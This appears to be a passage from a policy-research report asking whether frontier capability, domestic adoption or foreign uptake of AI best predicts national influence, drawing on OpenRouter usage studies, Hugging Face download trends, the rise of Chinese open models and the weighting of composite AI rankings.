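Developers also fake popularity. Hao He and colleagues, in a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, identified about six million suspected fake "stars", or marks of approval, on the software-sharing site GitHub. Downloads would be even easier to inflate. A program that requested a model's settings file from Hugging Face once a second would add 31.5 million downloads in a year if nobody filtered them out. That is almost twice the total that DeepSeek V3.2 had reached by May 2026. Counting only one download per user per day would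 reduce the program's contribution to 365. Counts of derivative models can also be inflated, in a less noticeable way. If students earn credits for open-source work, some will publish slightly altered copies of Qwen that nobody needs.

Testers can give a model new questions, as CAISI does with its unpublished tests, and find out within days whether it was tuned to a public benchmark. Nominal adoption is harder to detect because an auditor would have to visit firms and ask what they do differently, or wait years to see whether productivity rises.

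## Which measure has predicted influence better so far?

Nobody has shown that frontier capability, domestic adoption or foreign uptake forecasts a country's influence. The evidence comes from history, a few episodes since 2024, and statistical studies that predict outcomes other than influence. It favours frontier capability for some channels of influence and adoption for others, and most of it is weak.

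### What a fair test would need

In a fair test, the analyst chooses the outcome in advance, because influence is so loosely defined that examples chosen later can support either measure. An analyst could cite China's success in founding WAICO to support download counts, or the governments that lobbied for access to Fable 5 to support benchmarks. A better outcome would be a count, such as how many governments change a law, a vote or a contract within three years of a request from the country being assessed.

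The analyst also has to measure a country's AI position before the outcome, because influence can cause uptake. A government may buy American AI because it is already an American ally. Wealth and size need a correction too, because rich countries tend to be both heavy users of AI and influential. A simple version of the test would estimate

later influence = a + b₁F + b₂D + b₃U + c₁ × income + c₂ × population + c₃ × earlier influence + error

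where F is frontier capability, D is domestic adoption and U is foreign uptake. The three b's show how much each measure adds to a forecast once we know how rich, populous and influential the country already was. The analyst should estimate the formula on some countries and then try it on others, because a formula with this many terms can fit familiar data by luck.

The hardest requirement to meet is having enough countries. Microsoft estimates adoption for 147 economies, so an analyst could test whether domestic adoption predicts influence. But the United States and China make nearly all the models at or near the frontier, so b₁ would depend mostly on two countries that differ in many other ways.

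An analyst could instead study pairs of one supplier and one customer country. Two suppliers and 140 customers make 280 pairs, which might be enough to see whether countries that build more on Chinese models later move closer to China. This would test whether foreign uptake predicts influence, but not whether a frontier lead does, because on any given date China's best model is equally good for all 140 customers. Only changes in the lead over time could show its effect, and there are few years of data.

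### The closest studies

A measure can seem sensible and become standard yet predict almost nothing, as political scientists found when they tested one for military power. That measure, the capability ratio, compares two countries using figures such as troops, military spending, steel production and population. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that it was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of military disputes. They then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and it predicted the outcomes ten times better.

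No study has fully tested which measure better predicts influence, either for AI or for earlier digital technologies. Comin and Mestieri's work connects the use of technology to income, but not to influence over other countries. Murugan and colleagues cover 141 countries, but they only use the mix of jobs to predict AI adoption. They chose adoption because there is not yet enough data to study AI's effect on wages or employment across countries. AI's effect on diplomacy would be even harder to detect.

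The best forecasting test is about individual models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked 358 models on OpenRouter weekly from February 2024 to October 2026 in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, and estimated each model's capability from benchmark results collected by Artificial Analysis. A model one standard deviation more capable had about 15 times the share of tokens, after allowing for price, speed and developer.

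A frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period, and a year later about 4 percent of it was left. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of what it lost. Zhang and colleagues' formula for the decline is

rate at which a model loses share = 2.74 × rate at which its rivals' capability grows

with capability in standard deviations and each rival weighted by its share. If rivals improve by 0.02 standard deviations a week, an unchanged model loses about 5 percent of its share each week, which halves it in about 13 weeks. The formula matched the average rate of decline across twelve kinds of use, including in data that Zhang and colleagues had not used to estimate it.

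This is strong evidence that capability predicts which models people use, at least among customers who can switch as easily as OpenRouter's. A frontier model's share halved in nine weeks for programming and in seven months for role-play, but did not decline for translation.

Such rapid turnover makes a user base a poor basis for influence. A country whose models have half the market in March may have an eighth by December unless its labs keep releasing better ones. Translation may be an exception, and it matters to governments that serve people in many languages.

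### One change of lead with dates

Lambert and Brand date the rise of Chinese open models precisely enough to show whether capability or adoption moved first. No other change of lead among countries has dates that precise.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Alibaba releases Qwen 2.5, and Qwen's share of new derivatives begins a lasting rise |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 passes the best American open model on LMArena |
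| Start of March 2025 | American models still lead by 80 million total downloads |
| April 2025 | Alibaba releases Qwen3 and Meta releases Llama 4 |
| Late July 2025 | Chinese models pass American ones in total downloads |
| September 2025 | Qwen alone passes Llama in total downloads |

Chinese open models took the lead in capability about seven months before they took the lead in downloads, as we would expect if developers follow the best model. Artificial Analysis' index also shows the best Chinese open model passing the best American one in late 2024, so the date of the capability lead does not depend only on LMArena's voters.

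Seven months overstates the delay, however, because the totals include downloads from earlier years. Chinese models trailed American models by 80 million downloads at the start of March and led by 23 million at the end of July. They therefore averaged about 20 million more downloads a month than American models, although a change of data source in July may account for some of this. Developers had evidently begun to prefer Chinese models by the spring.

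Derivative counts suggest a different order, because developers were already moving to Qwen in the autumn of 2024, before any Chinese open model led on LMArena. Qwen had also briefly been the most popular base that June, but Lambert and Brand attribute most of that jump to spam. Adoption may have come first, or the small Qwen models may already have been the best of their size while the best large model was still American. A ranking of each country's best model can't show which explanation is right.

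Even without this complication, one episode proves little. We would see capability change first every time if it always led adoption, and half the time if the two were unrelated, so seeing that order once only doubles the odds that capability leads. Five independent changes of lead in the same order would multiply the odds by 32.

In those months, Alibaba also released many models in many sizes, and Llama 4 disappointed developers. DeepSeek took the lead in capability, but another company gained most of the downloads.

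### Why the best models did not keep their share

Open models spread even though American closed models stayed ahead of all of them throughout this period. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) tracks the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on OpenRouter.

| Week beginning | All tokens, trillions | Four American labs' closed models, trillions | Their share |
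|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Use of the closed models grew almost fortyfold, but in the first half of 2026 use of other models grew much faster. Open models had probably become good enough for the routine work of agents, which use so many tokens that a low price is attractive. A narrowing gap in capability explains this less well, because Epoch AI found that open models were slightly further behind in early 2026 than they had been on average since 2023.

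Zhang and colleagues estimate that among models of similar capability, a 10 percent lower price goes with about 7 percent more use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, finds only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use for the same price difference, but it compares all models regardless of quality. Because expensive models are usually better, that comparison hides much of the effect of price, so Zhang and colleagues' estimate is the better guide.

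The estimate of price sensitivity may still be too low, because expensive models can have advantages that benchmarks miss. Taken literally, Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that a model one standard deviation less capable would have to cost about a fiftieth as much to attract the same use. If customers are three times as sensitive to price as estimated, a price about a quarter as high would be enough. Open models cost roughly a tenth as much per token as closed ones, so their lower price could make up for such a gap in capability if customers are that sensitive, but not if the original estimate is right.

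Trust and convenience favour closed models, because some customers need a supplier they can hold liable. Taboga cites a study that found closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025 at roughly six times the price of open models, although open models reached about 90 percent of their performance. A year later many customers had switched to open models, so these advantages mostly delayed the move.

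Downloads also depend on how a developer presents and packages a model. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the bottom 80 percent, using 31 features such as the length of the documentation, the number of files and the size of the model. Given one popular and one unpopular model, the paper's best statistical model would pick out the popular one about 86 percent of the time, without using benchmark scores. Labs that make good models probably also write good documentation, so some of these features may reflect the quality of the model. But they also help to explain how Qwen can have far more downloads than a more capable rival.

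### Testing the measures by channel

The discussion above covers only who uses which model. The table shows how strong the evidence is that a high position on each measure leads to influence over other countries.

| Channel | Frontier capability | Domestic adoption | Foreign uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic weight | Weak | Strong for older technologies, absent so far for AI | Weak for paid models, absent for free ones |
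| Power to cut off access | Weak | Absent | Weak for closed models, absent for downloaded ones |
| Standards and defaults | Weak | Absent | Weak |
| Military strength | Strong for what models can do, absent for influence | Absent | Absent |

Domestic adoption has the best record of predicting economic weight, because differences in how much countries used older technologies explain much of why some became rich. Nobody has yet shown that using more AI has made countries grow faster.

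Benchmarks have been a poor guide to income from AI. Moonshot had annual revenue of about $300 million in June 2026, according to Taboga, compared with nearly $47 billion for Anthropic. A month later Moonshot released K3, which was only about five months behind the frontier. Demand then exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company had to pause new subscriptions. Even Anthropic's revenue is less than 0.2% of American output, so it adds little to the country's economic weight so far.

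Investors also seemed to doubt that a good model is enough. In the days around K3's release, shares in its Chinese rivals Zhipu and MiniMax fell 35 and 17 percent, while Alibaba, which has large cloud and shopping businesses as well as Qwen, lost less than 1 percent. Taboga warns that other news moved markets that week, so the release may not have caused all of these declines.

The order to Anthropic showed demand for access to frontier models but did not test what governments would concede to get it. American pressure may have prompted Malaysia's retraction over Huawei, but that dispute was about chips, which neither benchmark scores nor download counts measure.

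The evidence that foreign uptake predicts influence is strongest for standards and defaults, where most new derivative models start from Qwen, and Huawei's customers became locked in. But Sunbird and AI Singapore each built on a rival's model without much trouble. Chatham House thinks it is too early to say whether China or the United States has the better strategy. The models that help China's bid to write the rules are also close to the frontier, so capability may explain some of their influence.

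In tests relevant to military strength, American models have a large lead in finding and exploiting software flaws. These results are evidence of what the models can do, but there is no well-documented case of a government giving way to another because of such tools, though the governments involved might keep such a case secret. Carroll and Kenkel's result is another reason for caution, since counts of troops and steel also looked like obvious measures of military power. No international ranking measures how well armed forces have adopted AI.

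### Rankings that combine many measures

If different measures matter for different channels, an analyst might combine them into one score. The best-known attempt is Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, describe how it combines 42 indicators for 36 countries in eight groups. The tool rescales each indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100, averages the indicators within each group, and then averages the groups:

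score = sum of (group weight × group score) / sum of group weights

Four senior members of the Stanford team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the median. Research and development counts for 28.6 percent of the total, the economy for 22.9 percent and infrastructure for 17.1 percent. The other five groups, which include education and public opinion, share the rest. Website users can change the weights. With the default weights, the United States scored 70.1 for 2023, China 40.2 and Britain 27.2.

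This ranking can't show whether frontier performance or adoption matters more, because it includes very little data on either. None of its 42 indicators is a benchmark score. The closest is the number of notable models a country produced, which makes up 3.7 percent of the total, while journal articles and their citations make up 6.5 percent. The team considered the share of businesses that use AI, but left it out because the surveys cover too few countries.

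The rescaling can also lower a country's score when nothing has changed there. In 2023, private investment in AI was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. If the lowest country had almost none, China would score about 12 on this indicator. If American investment then doubled and China's stayed the same, China's score would fall to about 6.

That makes changes over time hard to interpret. In the 2025 edition, the United States scored 78.6 and China 37.0, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. The gap had grown from 30 points to 42, but Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* that the new edition also used fewer indicators.

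An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Avaria has a model that solves 90 of 100 benchmark tasks, and 30 percent of its adults use AI. Dunmere has a model that solves 60 of the tasks, but 70 percent of its adults use AI.

| Weight on adoption | Avaria | Dunmere | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72 | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 = 63 | Avaria |
| 60% | 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 54 | 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 66 | Dunmere |

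The two countries swap ranks when the weight on adoption rises above 43 percent, even though nothing in either country has changed. Weights above and below that threshold are both easy to defend.

The method of averaging also affects the size of the lead. A geometric average, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, penalises a country that is strong in one area and weak in another. With a 30 percent weight on adoption, it would cut Avaria's lead from 9 points to 2.

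Real rankings also depend on the weights chosen, mostly in the middle. The United States came first in all three of the Stanford tool's sub-indices for 2023, so no reweighting of those three could displace it. But only 9 points separated Britain in third place from Singapore in tenth, and Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight changes in weights can move such countries a long way. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) tested the media company Tortoise's Global AI Index, which ranks 62 countries, in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*. They drew many sets of weights at random and calculated how often each country landed in each position. The results depended on the weights, and some of the index's components overlapped so much that it partly counted the same strength twice.

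Some publishers now run such checks themselves. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) includes a test of its weights and averaging method, and both affected the ranks of a few countries, mainly those in the middle. Leaving out a single indicator, the share of energy from low-carbon sources, moved countries by a combined 34 places.

These checks show whether a ranking is stable, not whether it predicts anything. Fattorini and colleagues do not compare their scores with later growth, exports or diplomatic results. They mention regression as another way to set weights, which would mean estimating from data how much each ingredient counts, much as Carroll and Kenkel did for military disputes. But Carroll and Kenkel had a long record of disputes with known outcomes, and nobody has yet compiled a similar record for influence through AI.
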